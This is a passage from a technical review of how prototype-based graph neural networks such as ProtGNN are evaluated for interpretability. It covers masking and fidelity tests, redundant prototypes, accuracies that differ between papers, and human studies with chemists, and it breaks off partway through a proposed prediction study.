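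On BA-2Motifs, the edges whose scores changed were mostly outside the planted motif. Tai and colleagues propose that the model has learned a firm high or low score for some edges, while the scores of others simply follow their surroundings. Their remedy uses this difference. If an edge has importance m₁ in the first pass and m₂ in the second, its corrected importance is

$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m_1-m_2|)\,m_1\big),$$

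where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that goes from 0.80 to 0.78 keeps a score of 0.78, while an edge that goes from 0.80 to 0.30 drops to 0.40.

Tai and colleagues applied the correction to four models on four datasets. Agreement with the known structure improved in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points, with about 5% more computation. The effect on Fid- was mixed. For one model on the Mutagenicity dataset, agreement rose from 91.7% to 93.1% while Fid- got worse, from 0.37% to 1.22%. They think distribution shift and redundancy cause such cases, so the objections to fidelity scores also apply here.

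An explanation can pass the check without being faithful. In the coloured-graph example, when the model receives only the green node, there are no more blue nodes than red ones, so it selects the green node again. The explanation is therefore perfectly consistent, even though it is irrelevant.

The experiments did not include ProtGNN, but Tai and colleagues expect ProtGNN+, the version with a subgraph sampler, to behave like the models that limit the size of their explanations. This would be easy to check by giving ProtGNN+ each fragment its sampler had selected, running the sampler again for the same prototype, and counting how many edges stayed the same, with random connected fragments as a baseline.

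## Changing or removing the prototypes themselves

One can test whether a prototype matters by deleting it, which avoids the damage to molecules that removing atoms causes. Liu and colleagues did this for ProtGNN and PGIB and found that, on most datasets, the prototypes that should have mattered most predicted the label no better than the rest. Proszewska and Siddharth altered the subgraphs that represent the prototypes and found that the explanations of individual graphs hardly changed. Both findings cast doubt on the claim that these networks use what their prototypes show, although duplicate prototypes and the design of the tests partly explain the results.

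### From one molecule to a whole class

Fid+ can't show whether any one prototype matters for mutagens in general, because it averages over fragments that each belong to one molecule. Suppose a test set contains ten mutagenic molecules and ProtGNN+ highlights a different fragment in each. If removing the fragment changes the prediction every time, Fid+ is perfect, even though the prototype in the published figure may have influenced only one of the ten predictions.

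Masking a prototype's similarity score directly tests whether the prototype affects predictions. In ProtGNN, setting one score to zero for every test molecule removes only that prototype. The encoder still processes whole molecules, which avoids the main objection to removing atoms. The last layer receives combinations of scores that did not occur in training, but the effect is easy to calculate because the layer only adds the scores up.

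Liu and colleagues rank the prototypes by how much their weights differ between the classes and treat the top share as important. Fid+ is the drop in the probability of the true class when they mask the important prototypes, and Fid- is the drop when they mask all the others. At a "sparsity" of 50% the top half counts as important, and at 75% the top quarter. ProtGNN has ten prototypes on a two-class task, so five count as important at 50% and two at 75%. For their own model, GraphOracle, they mask the similarities to its pool of subgraphs (100 on MUTAG) in the same way.

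They ran the test five times on each of six datasets, at sparsity levels from 50% to 75%. Three of the datasets are new here. BACE has 1,513 molecules, labelled by whether they inhibit a human enzyme. BA-LRP has 20,000 synthetic graphs grown by two rules. HIN has 1,760 networks of face-to-face contacts in a hospital, each centred on a doctor or a nurse. The table gives Fid+ followed by Fid- at 50% sparsity, in percentage points.

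| Dataset | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 3.89 / 3.40 | −0.34 / 21.53 | 32.80 / 0.06 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.01 / 0.09 | 4.10 / 14.26 | 20.91 / 0.00 |
| BACE | 12.75 / 8.48 | 5.52 / 1.64 | 26.22 / 0.01 |
| BA-2Motifs | 7.67 / 12.27 | −0.17 / 1.12 | 26.62 / 0.14 |
| BA-LRP | 0.01 / 0.00 | −0.06 / 43.97 | 29.25 / −0.39 |
| HIN | 0.17 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 31.53 | 27.13 / 0.42 |

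GraphOracle's published Fid+ scores on BA-LRP match the HIN figures at every level, which looks like a copying error. The value of 29.25 follows from the published difference between the two scores.

Liu and colleagues summarise each result by subtracting Fid- from Fid+. On MUTAG, the difference is 0.50 for ProtGNN, −21.87 for PGIB and 32.74 for GraphOracle. They conclude that ProtGNN and PGIB do not explain whole classes effectively.

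### What the difference measures

Let p be the probability of the true class with all prototypes present, p_only the probability with only the important ones, and p_rest the probability with only the others. Then

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+-\mathrm{Fid}^-=(p-p_{\text{rest}})-(p-p_{\text{only}})=p_{\text{only}}-p_{\text{rest}} .$$

The original prediction cancels out, so the score only compares two groups of prototypes. At 50% sparsity the groups are the same size, and a random ranking would score about 0. ProtGNN's 0.50 on MUTAG therefore shows that the five prototypes with the most class-specific weights predict the label about as well as the other five, not that the prototypes are useless.

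A near-random ranking of prototypes would not be surprising for ProtGNN, because tiny differences in weight may decide the order and the ranking ignores similarity. Ranking prototypes by weight times average similarity would be a fairer test of which ones matter and would not require retraining.

At 75% sparsity, ProtGNN's difference on MUTAG falls to −3.63. This level compares two prototypes with eight, and two random prototypes would usually do worse than eight, so a negative difference is expected even if the ranking isn't bad. Liu and colleagues report no random baseline at any level. GraphOracle still scores 32.20 at this level, which is impressive, although a quarter of its pool is 25 subgraphs.

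Accuracy also affects the scores, because they track the probability of the true class. Masking lowers that probability for graphs that the network had classified correctly and tends to raise it for the others. If a network is always 95% confident and masking reduces every prediction to 50%, Fid+ is 37 points at 91% accuracy, 25 points at 78%, and under 4 points at 54%. The first two accuracies are those of GraphOracle and ProtGNN on MUTAG in these experiments. The third is PGIB's on BA-2Motifs, so its low Fid+ there is almost meaningless.

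Liu and colleagues designed the mask for GraphOracle, since the usual method of deleting parts of the input doesn't fit a model that works with a list of similarities. They used the same mask on all three models for consistency. This may favor GraphOracle, but the mask suits ProtGNN fairly well because it acts on exactly the numbers that ProtGNN adds up. GraphOracle had two other advantages. Its training includes a term that rewards subgraphs for belonging clearly to one class, which is close to what the test measures. They also searched over many settings for GraphOracle with explainability as one of the goals, but ran the two rivals mostly with their published settings.

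GraphOracle's own scores are harder to interpret than ProtGNN's, where each weight belongs to exactly one prototype. On most datasets, GraphOracle has two layers after the similarities, and the ranking uses the weights of the second. Those weights multiply the first layer's outputs, each of which can mix the similarities to all the subgraphs. A high weight in position 7 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that subgraph 7 matters, unless training kept the first layer close to one-to-one.

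### How PGIB can do without its prototypes

One cause of PGIB's poor scores is its design. PGIB first estimates the probability that each node belongs to the key part of the graph. It replaces the embeddings of unlikely nodes with random noise, pools the result into one vector, and compares that vector with seven prototypes per class, using the same similarity formula as ProtGNN. During training, Seo and colleagues merge the 30% of prototype pairs whose scores are most similar across the training graphs and add up their weights.

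PGIB's last layer receives both the similarity scores and the pooled vector, so the network can classify a molecule from the vector without using the prototypes. It seems to do so on MUTAG, where masking the important prototypes left the probability of the true class almost unchanged. Keeping only the important prototypes lowered that probability by about 21.5 points at every level from 50% to 75%. If the classification depended heavily on the prototypes, the drop should have grown as fewer of them remained. The constant drop suggests that it comes from masking the pooled vector, and Liu and colleagues also blame this part of the design.

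The masking test shows most firmly that a reader who sees PGIB's prototypes and their weights sees only part of the calculation, and apparently a small part on MUTAG, BA-LRP and HIN. Training PGIB without the direct connection from the vector to the last layer would show whether its accuracy depends on that connection. ProtGNN has no such connection, so masking all ten of its prototypes would give every molecule the same prediction.

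### When one prototype stands in for another

When Liu and colleagues masked half of ProtGNN's prototypes on the Mutagenicity dataset, its predictions hardly changed, whichever half they masked. ProtGNN has to use some of its prototypes, so this is probably because the prototypes are redundant.

In a two-class ProtGNN with its starting weights, a mutagenic molecule might be at d² = 0.01 from all five mutagenic prototypes and d² = 1 from the other five. Each mutagenic prototype then scores log 100 = 4.61, and each of the others scores 0.69. The class scores are 23.0 and 3.5, so the predicted probability that the molecule is mutagenic is nearly 100%. Masking three mutagenic and two non-mutagenic prototypes leaves class scores of 9.2 and 2.1, which still give a probability of 99.9%. Keeping only those five also gives a probability of nearly 100%. Fid+ and Fid- are therefore both close to 0,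 as they are on the Mutagenicity dataset, but masking all five mutagenic prototypes would reduce the probability to 3%.

Redundant prototypes are common in other prototype networks. According to *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), most repeated prototypes in image classifiers add no new detail, perhaps because researchers set the number per class too high in advance. In *ProtoryNet* (2020), a text classifier that assigns each sentence to its closest prototype, more than 40% of the sentences go to one prototype and fewer than 0.01% go to the least used. Removing rarely used prototypes after training did not seem to hurt performance.

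Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, pruned prototypes from the image model ProtoPNet that supposedly showed only background. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing about 108 of 2,000 prototypes lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%. They took this as a sign that the background prototypes still played a significant role. The evidence is weak, because the drop of 1.1 points is smaller than the standard deviations over four runs (1.3 and 1.8), and accuracy rose slightly on a dataset of animals.

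Removing prototypes can also reduce accuracy. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a skin cancer classifier that became substantially less accurate when researchers removed ten unwanted prototypes from its 21. The researchers then added 25 new candidates to the original 21 and removed the same ten, along with nine of the new ones that focused on background. The remaining 27 prototypes matched the original accuracy. The effect of masking a prototype therefore depends on which other prototypes the model has.

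For ProtGNN, this problem can be solved completely by testing every subset of prototypes. Ten prototypes have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and plain ProtGNN needs to compute each molecule's ten similarity scores only once. Testing every subset on the 19 MUTAG test molecules therefore takes fewer than 20,000 small sums. The results could be used to calculate each prototype's Shapley value and to find the smallest group whose removal changes most predictions. Two duplicate prototypes would then share the credit, even if removing either one alone has little effect.

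### Altering the subgraphs behind the prototypes

Masking tests the prototype vector, but not the subgraph that a reader sees. AIM, a set of ten metrics by Proszewska and Siddharth, includes a test of the subgraph. The metrics cover accuracy (A), explanations of individual inputs (I) and explanations of the whole model (M). All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Metric | How it works |
|---|---|
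| A1, accuracy on inputs | Jaccard overlap between the highlighted nodes and the known structure |
| A2, accuracy of prototypes | Closeness of each known structure to the nearest prototype, by graph edit distance |
| I1, sufficiency | Keep the highlighted nodes and a random half of the rest; count unchanged predictions |
| I2, necessity | Delete the highlighted nodes and a random half of the rest; count changed predictions |
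| I3, robustness to nodes | Change 10% of the other nodes; compare the new highlight with the old one |
| I4, robustness to edges | The same, removing 10% of the other edges and adding some new ones |
| I5, consistency | Produce the explanation twice and compare |
| M1, correctness for nodes | Change half the node features in every prototype; see how far the highlights move |
| M2, correctness for edges | The same, adding or removing edges with a probability of 50% per pair of nodes |
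| M3, redundancy | Correlate the similarity scores of each pair of prototypes; a high correlation lowers the metric |

Proszewska and Siddharth compared ProtGNN with two graph kernel networks, KerGNN and GKNN, and with a GIN and a GAT. A graph kernel network learns small graphs, called filters, and compares them with the surroundings of every node, for example by counting the walks that the two have in common. A filter is already a graph, so unlike a ProtGNN prototype it needs no projection.

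The table shows A1, then A2. Proszewska and Siddharth designed XGKN, an improved kernel network, after seeing the results for the others.

| Model | BA-2Motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | 0.33 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| GKNN | 0.49 / 0.80 | 0.17 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.77 |
| KerGNN | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.10 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| XGKN | 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.31 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
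| GIN | 0.51 / – | 0.21 / – | 0.78 / – |

ProtGNN has perfect accuracy on BA-2Motifs, but its overlap of 0.33 is not far above the 5/25 = 0.20 that highlighting all 25 nodes would score. An overlap of 0.33 could mean that it highlights five nodes and about half are right, or that it highlights 15 nodes that include the whole shape. A2 also lacks a baseline. Adding one edge to a chain of five nodes can make a ring, and adding two can make a house, so a random fragment might score well.

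Proszewska and Siddharth produced these highlights with Shapley value sampling, not ProtGNN's own sampler. They tried four outside methods and chose this one for ProtGNN mainly for its speed. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer reached an overlap of 0.76 for ProtGNN, against 0.65 for Shapley value sampling, so ProtGNN's last place on that dataset partly reflects the choice of explainer. Proszewska and Siddharth also set the highlighting cut-off to maximize overlap, which makes all the A1 scores somewhat optimistic.

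ProtGNN did better than the kernel networks on sufficiency and necessity. A network that changes its prediction after any damage would do well on necessity but badly on sufficiency, so fragility alone can't explain why ProtGNN did better on both. Larger highlighted regions could explain it, because they leave less of the graph outside the explanation. AIM has no metric for size because Proszewska and Siddharth consider small explanations an unreliable sign of quality. Each network also had its own explainer, so the comparison is between combinations of network and explainer.

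ProtGNN was less robust than the kernel networks, meaning that its highlights shifted more when small changes elsewhere in the graph did not change the prediction. Proszewska and Siddharth attribute this to the sampling of subgraphs. ProtGNN and the kernel networks all had low consistency, especially on real data, so running the explainer again could produce a noticeably different highlight.

The last three metrics concern the prototypes most directly. Proszewska and Siddharth found that altering the prototypes or filters barely changed the highlighted parts of the input graphs, and that many prototypes and filters gave strongly correlated scores. They suggest that the networks may not use the learned patterns as effectively as intended.

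Redundancy can't explain the first of these results, because M1 and M2 alter all the prototypes at once and leave no intact duplicate. The encoder might explain it, though. If a few atoms dominate a molecule's embedding, they will dominate its comparison with any prototype, scrambled or not, and the explainer will keep highlighting them. The highlights would then reflect the encoder more than the prototypes.

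A small change in the highlights must also be compared with a baseline, since two unrelated highlights that each cover 80% of a molecule overlap by about 0.67. A more direct version of the test would scramble the subgraph behind a prototype, replace the prototype with the scrambled subgraph's embedding, and measure the accuracy of the network's predictions. If accuracy did not drop, the predictions would not depend on the details of the pictured subgraph.

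The printed formula for M3 is also flawed because it divides the sum of the correlations by twice the number of pairs. If the code does the same, a set of identical prototypes scores 0.5 instead of 0, and the metric understates redundancy.

XGKN shows that such metrics can guide design. It counts only the walks that start at the node being examined, and it summarises the similarities in a way that encourages filters to concentrate on particular nodes. In tests, its explanations became more accurate and followed changes in the filters more closely, while the model's accuracy stayed level with that of the other models. No one has yet redesigned ProtGNN in this way.

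### One model, three accuracies

ProtGNN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs is 51% in one paper, 99.6% in another and 100% in a third. Its reported accuracy on MUTAG also varies widely, though less than on BA-2Motifs.

| Source | Runs | MUTAG | BA-2Motifs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 76.7 (GCN), 90.7 (GIN), 78.3 (GAT) | – |
| Seo and colleagues | 10 | 80.5 | – |
| Christiansen and colleagues | 5 | 82 | 51 |
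| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 78.0 | 99.6 |
| Proszewska and Siddharth | 10 | 89.4 | 100.0 |

The encoder may explain part of ProtGNN's failure, because Liu and colleagues' GIN solved BA-2Motifs while their GCN stayed near chance. But it can't explain all of it, because Christiansen and colleagues also built PIGNN on a GCN, and it reached at least 98% on the same graphs on which ProtGNN failed. Their node features include triangle counts, which nearly reveal the class, since a house contains a triangle and a ring doesn't. ProtGNN's failure on these graphs therefore looks more like a problem with pooling or training than a limit of the encoder.

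The graphs also differ. Christiansen and colleagues used graphs with an average of 30 nodes and two features per node. Liu and colleagues used graphs with 25 nodes and ten features, and Proszewska and Siddharth left out node features. Two results are therefore not comparable merely because their datasets have the same name.

On MUTAG, the gap between 78.0% and 89.4% is about two test molecules per run, but it is nearly four standard errors if the runs are independent. Tuning may explain some of the gap, because Liu and colleagues mostly kept ProtGNN's original settings, whereas Proszewska and Siddharth optimised theirs for accuracy. PGIB has a similar gap, with 85.0% in its own paper and 75.0% in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

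A published picture of prototypes comes from one run of one of these implementations. If that run classifies at chance, its prototypes show that training failed but show little about the method. For example, PGIB finds both the house and the ring in BA-2Motifs in Seo and colleagues' figure, but misses the house in Liu and colleagues' later figure. However, Liu and colleagues' PGIB averaged 54% accuracy on that dataset, so it had hardly learned the task. Any such picture should include the test accuracy of the exact network it shows, along with the network's encoder, node features and random seed.

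Two networks with similar accuracy could still have different prototypes, since they can solve BA-2Motifs by different rules. To check, one can compute every prototype's scores on the same test graphs in both trained networks, then use M3's correlations to match each prototype in the first network to the most strongly correlated one in the second. A prototype that reappears in nine of ten runs is a finding about the method, but one that appears only once may be an accident of that run, even if it matches the chemistry well.

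### Similarity that people can't see

Hoffmann and colleagues tested image prototypes in ways that nobody has yet tried on graphs. They argue that a ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. In their experiments with bird photographs, faint noise moved a match from a bird's head to its stomach, and compression artifacts changed the scores. These results show that the network can match patches that look different to a person and can score patches differently when they look alike.

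The failures were common. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, they tried to make any of the five most similar prototypes match a different place. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and 93.0% with another. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

The compression marks were just as influential. With one encoder, accuracy was 80.2% when the test photographs had the same compression as the training photographs, and 44.8% when they had none. Compressing training images at random made the scores steadier but did not fully solve the problem.

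The compression experiment would also work well on molecules, because some data files list hydrogen atoms explicitly and others leave them out. One could add explicit hydrogens to the graphs of half the mutagenic training molecules, train ProtGNN, and then compare its similarity scores for test molecules with and without hydrogens. A large change would mean that the network had matched molecules partly by whether their files listed hydrogens. This could happen by accident in any dataset that combines several sources.

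The noise experiment would work almost unchanged on text graphs, since each word starts as a vector of real numbers to which one can add a little noise. It is harder to repeat on molecules, because atom types are discrete and can't be changed imperceptibly. A rough equivalent is to change one atom or bond far from the highlighted fragment and see whether the match moves to a different part of the molecule. A chemist would have to confirm that the edit is irrelevant to the label.

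### Other image tests worth borrowing

Schlinge and colleagues applied 22 metrics to three image models on four datasets. They trained the models somewhat differently from the original papers and expected lower performance, so their results are better evidence about the metrics than about the models' best performance.

The easiest metrics to borrow count how many prototypes contribute to a decision. ProtoPNet explanations usually show a handful, but for an average bird photograph about 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes scored at least a tenth as high as the best one. ProtGNN has only ten prototypes, so the problem is smaller, but a figure showing three of them may still omit much of the sum that produces the prediction. A related metric is the ratio of negative to positive weights in the last layer. On a dataset of animal attributes, ProtoPNet had 95 negative weights for every 100 positive ones,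 so resemblance to a prototype often counted against a label. ProtGNN's design does not rule out negative weights.

Two metrics for how distinct the prototypes are would also transfer without changes: the average angle between prototypes of the same class, and the entropy of a prototype's scores across the test set. Schlinge and colleagues count low entropy as good, but a prototype that gives every graph the same score has an entropy of 0, the best possible value, even though it doesn't help tell any of them apart.

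The most useful test to transfer from images to molecules may be part consistency, which measures whether a prototype matches the same part of the object in every image. Testing this on birds requires people to mark beaks and wings in thousands of photographs, but standard chemistry software can find nitro groups, amino groups and rings in molecules automatically. One could run ProtGNN+ on every molecule in the Mutagenicity test set and record which groups appear in the fragment that matches each prototype. If a prototype drawn as a nitro group matched nitro groups in 90% of the molecules that have one, the drawing would be a fair label for it. Its matches in molecules without a nitro group would be just as informative, because they would show what else the network treats as similar.

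A final option is to reject a prototype and retrain the network. *But that's not why* (2022) compares this with masking for image prototypes that fall outside the object. Masking only deletes these prototypes, whereas retraining with a penalty for the rejected patterns moved them onto the object and reduced accuracy by less than 3%. With ProtGNN, a chemist could reject every prototype that shows only a ring. If prototypes showing nitro groups replaced them and accuracy held up, the task would not require rings. The original network might still have relied on rings, and masking would test that, so a careful study would do both.

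## Studies with chemists and other people

Masking a prototype can show whether a network uses it, but it takes a study with people to find out whether chemists learn anything from the prototype's drawing. In the most relevant study so far, chemists judged explanations from a GNN called SEAL and from several rival methods, and they clearly preferred SEAL's. However, they judged only how well the highlighted atoms fitted chemical knowledge. In studies of image prototypes, people often believed wrong predictions that came with an explanation. No published study seems to have asked people to predict the output of a prototype-based GNN.

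### What a study can ask

The question put to participants determines which claim about "meaningful structure" a study can support.

| Question | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Which explanation looks right? | Recognition |
| Does the highlighted part look like the prototype? | Recognition, and generality if people answer for many inputs |
| What will the model predict? | Usefulness |
| Is this prediction wrong? | Usefulness |

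People can answer the top two questions without knowing anything about the model, so their answers measure plausibility. The other two have correct answers, so researchers can check people's responses against the model's output or the true label. None of the four questions directly tests whether the network uses the structure in the drawing. The closest test is to ask people what the model will predict after a specific change to the molecule.

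### What the chemists preferred

SEAL, a 2025 model that doesn't use prototypes, cuts a molecule into chemically sensible fragments, computes a contribution for each, and adds these up to get its prediction. It also limits message passing between fragments, so that each contribution mainly reflects one fragment.

Its developers gave chemists 19 questions, each about a different randomly selected compound. For each question, the chemists saw the compound and nine copies of it with different atoms marked in red, and had to choose the copy that best highlighted the atoms that contribute most to making the compound soluble in water. All participants had at least a master's degree in chemistry. The developers shuffled the nine copies, hid which method had produced each one, and marked about half the atoms in each copy.

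Two of the nine options were controls, one marking random atoms and the other marking random fragments cut by the standard BRICS rules for splitting molecules. The second control matters because SEAL always marks whole fragments, which may look tidier to a chemist than scattered atoms. The description of the study mentions seven other explanation methods, but the appendix lists six, which with SEAL and the two controls makes nine.

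SEAL got the most votes on 14 of the 19 questions. If the winners had been chosen at random, it would have won about two. The table lists the number of questions won alongside fidelity scores that the developers measured separately for solubility. Because solubility is a number, Fid+ and Fid- are the changes in the predicted value after removing the top 30% of atoms and after keeping only those atoms, respectively.

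| Method | Questions won | Fid+ (higher is better) | Fid- (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 14 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Deconvolution | 5 | 1.54 | 4.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 1.30 | 5.33 |
| Input × gradient | 3 | 2.44 | 4.45 |
| Saliency | 0 | 2.56 | 4.64 |
| GNNExplainer | 0 | 2.82 | 4.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 3.37 | 4.31 |

The wins add up to more than 19, probably because methods that marked the same atoms shared a win.

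SEAL has by far the best Fid- but the worst Fid+. Among the other six methods, the two that the chemists liked most have the worst scores on both measures, and the three that never won have the highest Fid+. The scores vary a lot between data splits and have the usual problems of removal tests, so the exact order is unreliable. Still, the table contains no evidence that the chemists tended to vote for explanations that reflected what the networks were using.

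This is not surprising, because the question was about the compound and did not mention a model, so a chemist could answer it from textbook knowledge. *MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) explains that polar groups generally make a molecule more soluble and large non-polar carbon structures make it less so. A program that coloured every oxygen and nitrogen atom red, without any neural network, might have won many of the 19 questions, and would have been a harder control to beat than random atoms. The random controls show that the chemists had real preferences, but not that these preferences are evidence about SEAL's reasoning.

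The study's description gives the chemists' qualifications but not how many took part, so a reader can't tell whether a win on one compound reflects three votes or 30, or how well the result would hold up with other chemists.

A similar vote on ProtGNN's prototypes would test whether chemists recognize the prototypes, and could easily mislead. On MUTAG, they would probably choose a prototype with a nitro group over one that shows only rings, although nitro groups probably do little to separate the classes.

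### How few papers involve people at all

Despite its limits, the SEAL study is unusual because it involved people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers. They found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 128 included a human study (0.7% of the 18,254), 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

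This figure is almost certainly too low, because nobody checked the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues searched for words such as "human" or "user" directly before words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but their list did not include "study". A paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study", as SEAL's does, would not have matched. They acknowledge that the search was imprecise and note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Nauta and colleagues, who read a much smaller set of papers from leading conferences, found human evaluations in about one in five. The share depends on which papers one counts, but it is clearly a minority.

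The 109 papers without a study also mentioned people, which is why the search found them. Some relied on explainability by design, as Zhang and colleagues did. Others compared explanations with data that people had labelled earlier, which is useful but doesn't show whether anyone understands the explanations.

The studies that did take place were often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Many used students instead of the intended users, and several relied on two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative.

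### Believing explanations of wrong predictions

Researchers have tested image prototypes more thoroughly. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each, covering two prototype models and two heatmap methods. The prototype models were ProtoPNet, which ProtGNN imitates, and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Both classified photographs of birds into 200 species. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

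In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct.

| Model | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

A short calculation shows how little such judgements would help. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a user accepts only the predictions that look convincing. With ProtoPNet's figures, the accepted predictions would be right

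$$\frac{0.8\times0.732}{0.8\times0.732+0.2\times0.536}\approx 85\%$$

of the time, compared with 80% for a user who accepted everything. With ProtoTree's figures, the result would be 81%. In exchange for these small gains, the user would reject about a quarter to a third of the correct predictions.

Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. They may well be right, but the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from a general tendency to say yes. It had no group without explanations, because participants who saw neither an explanation nor a species name would have had no basis for judging the predictions. A group shown randomly chosen prototypes would have solved this problem. If that group had also believed about half of the wrong predictions, the content of the prototypes would not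 have been the cause.

In a second task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. When the model's prediction was correct, they chose the right option 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. ProtoPNet's explanations therefore contain some usable information, at least when people can compare several of them. In practice, users usually see only the explanation for the predicted class.

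ProtoTree's poor results do not seem to come from confusion about decision trees, since participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree. They also rated their understanding of the methods fairly high, at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. Asking chemists whether they understand a prototype is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

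The study also compared people's similarity ratings with the models' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues looked for a negative rank correlation and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither significant. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, correspond to only about ten data points. With so few, the test could miss even a fairly strong relationship, so this is weak evidence that ProtoPNet's similarity scores differ from people's ratings.

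### Clear prototypes with poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) provide better evidence on that point in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They criticise HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a scale, hiding the similarity scores, and marking each prototype with a rectangle that can cover more than the network responds to. They instead outlined the exact region and asked people to make simple choices. Online workers had to pass a qualification test, and each batch of ten questions included two with known answers to catch careless responses.

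They tested six prototype models on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives. The table gives the share of prototypes that people accepted as showing a relevant part of the subject, the share of matches where people thought the prototype and the highlighted region showed the same thing, and how often people guessed the model's prediction correctly.

| Model | Prototype accepted | Match accepted | Prediction guessed |
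|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The gap between the first two columns is the most important result for ProtGNN. People accepted nearly all of ProtoTree's and TesNet's prototypes but rejected more than half of the matches. Clear prototypes are therefore only weak evidence that the network finds the same thing in a new image.

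Davoodi and colleagues offer a convincing reason for the bad matches. A classifier only needs an image to be closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of other classes, so the image and the prototype don't have to look alike. With only one prototype for each of the seven classes, TesNet classified the animal photographs with about 88% accuracy, although the matched regions looked very little like the prototypes. The same could happen in a ProtGNN.

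The high figures in the last column don't show that participants understood what the prototypes depict. Participants saw the ten prototypes with the highest scores, each with a class number and a confidence value, and were instructed to look at the class numbers and guess which class the model chose. Someone who ignored the pictures and added up the confidence values for each class would probably have done just as well. The researchers had also removed every photograph for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the model's decision. The results show that people can follow a weighted vote, and that they struggle when each prototype counts toward several classes, as in ProtoPool.

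With ProtGNN's ten prototypes, the same task would be even easier. A useful prediction task has to make people rely on the drawings.

### Predicting what a model will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output with the help of its explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes a protocol in which participants predict the model's outputs first without explanations and then with them. The improvement in their predictions measures how much the explanations help.

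Showing people the explanation of the input they have to judge can give away the answer. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study that avoided this in two ways. In forward simulation, participants study 16 examples with explanations, then predict the model's output on new inputs without explanations. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its prediction and explanation, then predict what the model will do when the input changes. For text classification, none of the five explanation types clearly helped in the forward test. These explanations were not graph prototypes, but the result is a reason not to assume that a sensible-looking explanation will help people predict a model's output.

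The closest study for GNNs is *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Ten people looked at predictions for five papers in the Cora citation network. For each paper, they saw the surrounding graph and two subgraphs offered as explanations, one that reproduced the GNN's prediction well and one that did not. They rated how well each subgraph reproduced the prediction and whether they would accept it as an explanation. Acceptance was clearly higher for the subgraphs that reproduced the prediction well.

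But the participants did not have to predict anything, because bar charts showed them the network's output for the full graph and for each subgraph. They could answer by comparing the charts. The 100 ratings also came from only ten people, so they are not independent observations. The study shows that people prefer explanations whose output visibly matches the original, but not whether they could have worked out the output themselves.

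Prediction studies also often have few participants. *InterroLang* (2023), which presents a dialogue system that explains language models, tested prediction with six participants, four of whom were its authors.

To avoid the expense of human studies, some researchers replace people with models. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), a second network learns to imitate the original network using the original network's explanations, which are rated more highly the better the imitation is. Large language models could replace the second network without training, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanations, for example by working out the answer from the input. Chemists can do the same, so studies with people also need to control for this.

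### A prediction study for ProtGNN

Suppose researchers train ProtGNN on the Mutagenicity dataset and hold out a tenth of its 4,337 molecules. They could randomly assign chemists to three groups. Everyone would first study the same 16 example molecules with the network's predictions. The groups would then differ in what else they saw:

- The no-explanation group sees only the examples.
- The prototype group also sees all ten prototype drawings, each with its class.
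- The random-prototype group sees ten random pieces of training molecules instead, with the same classes and similar sizes, presented as if they were the prototypes.

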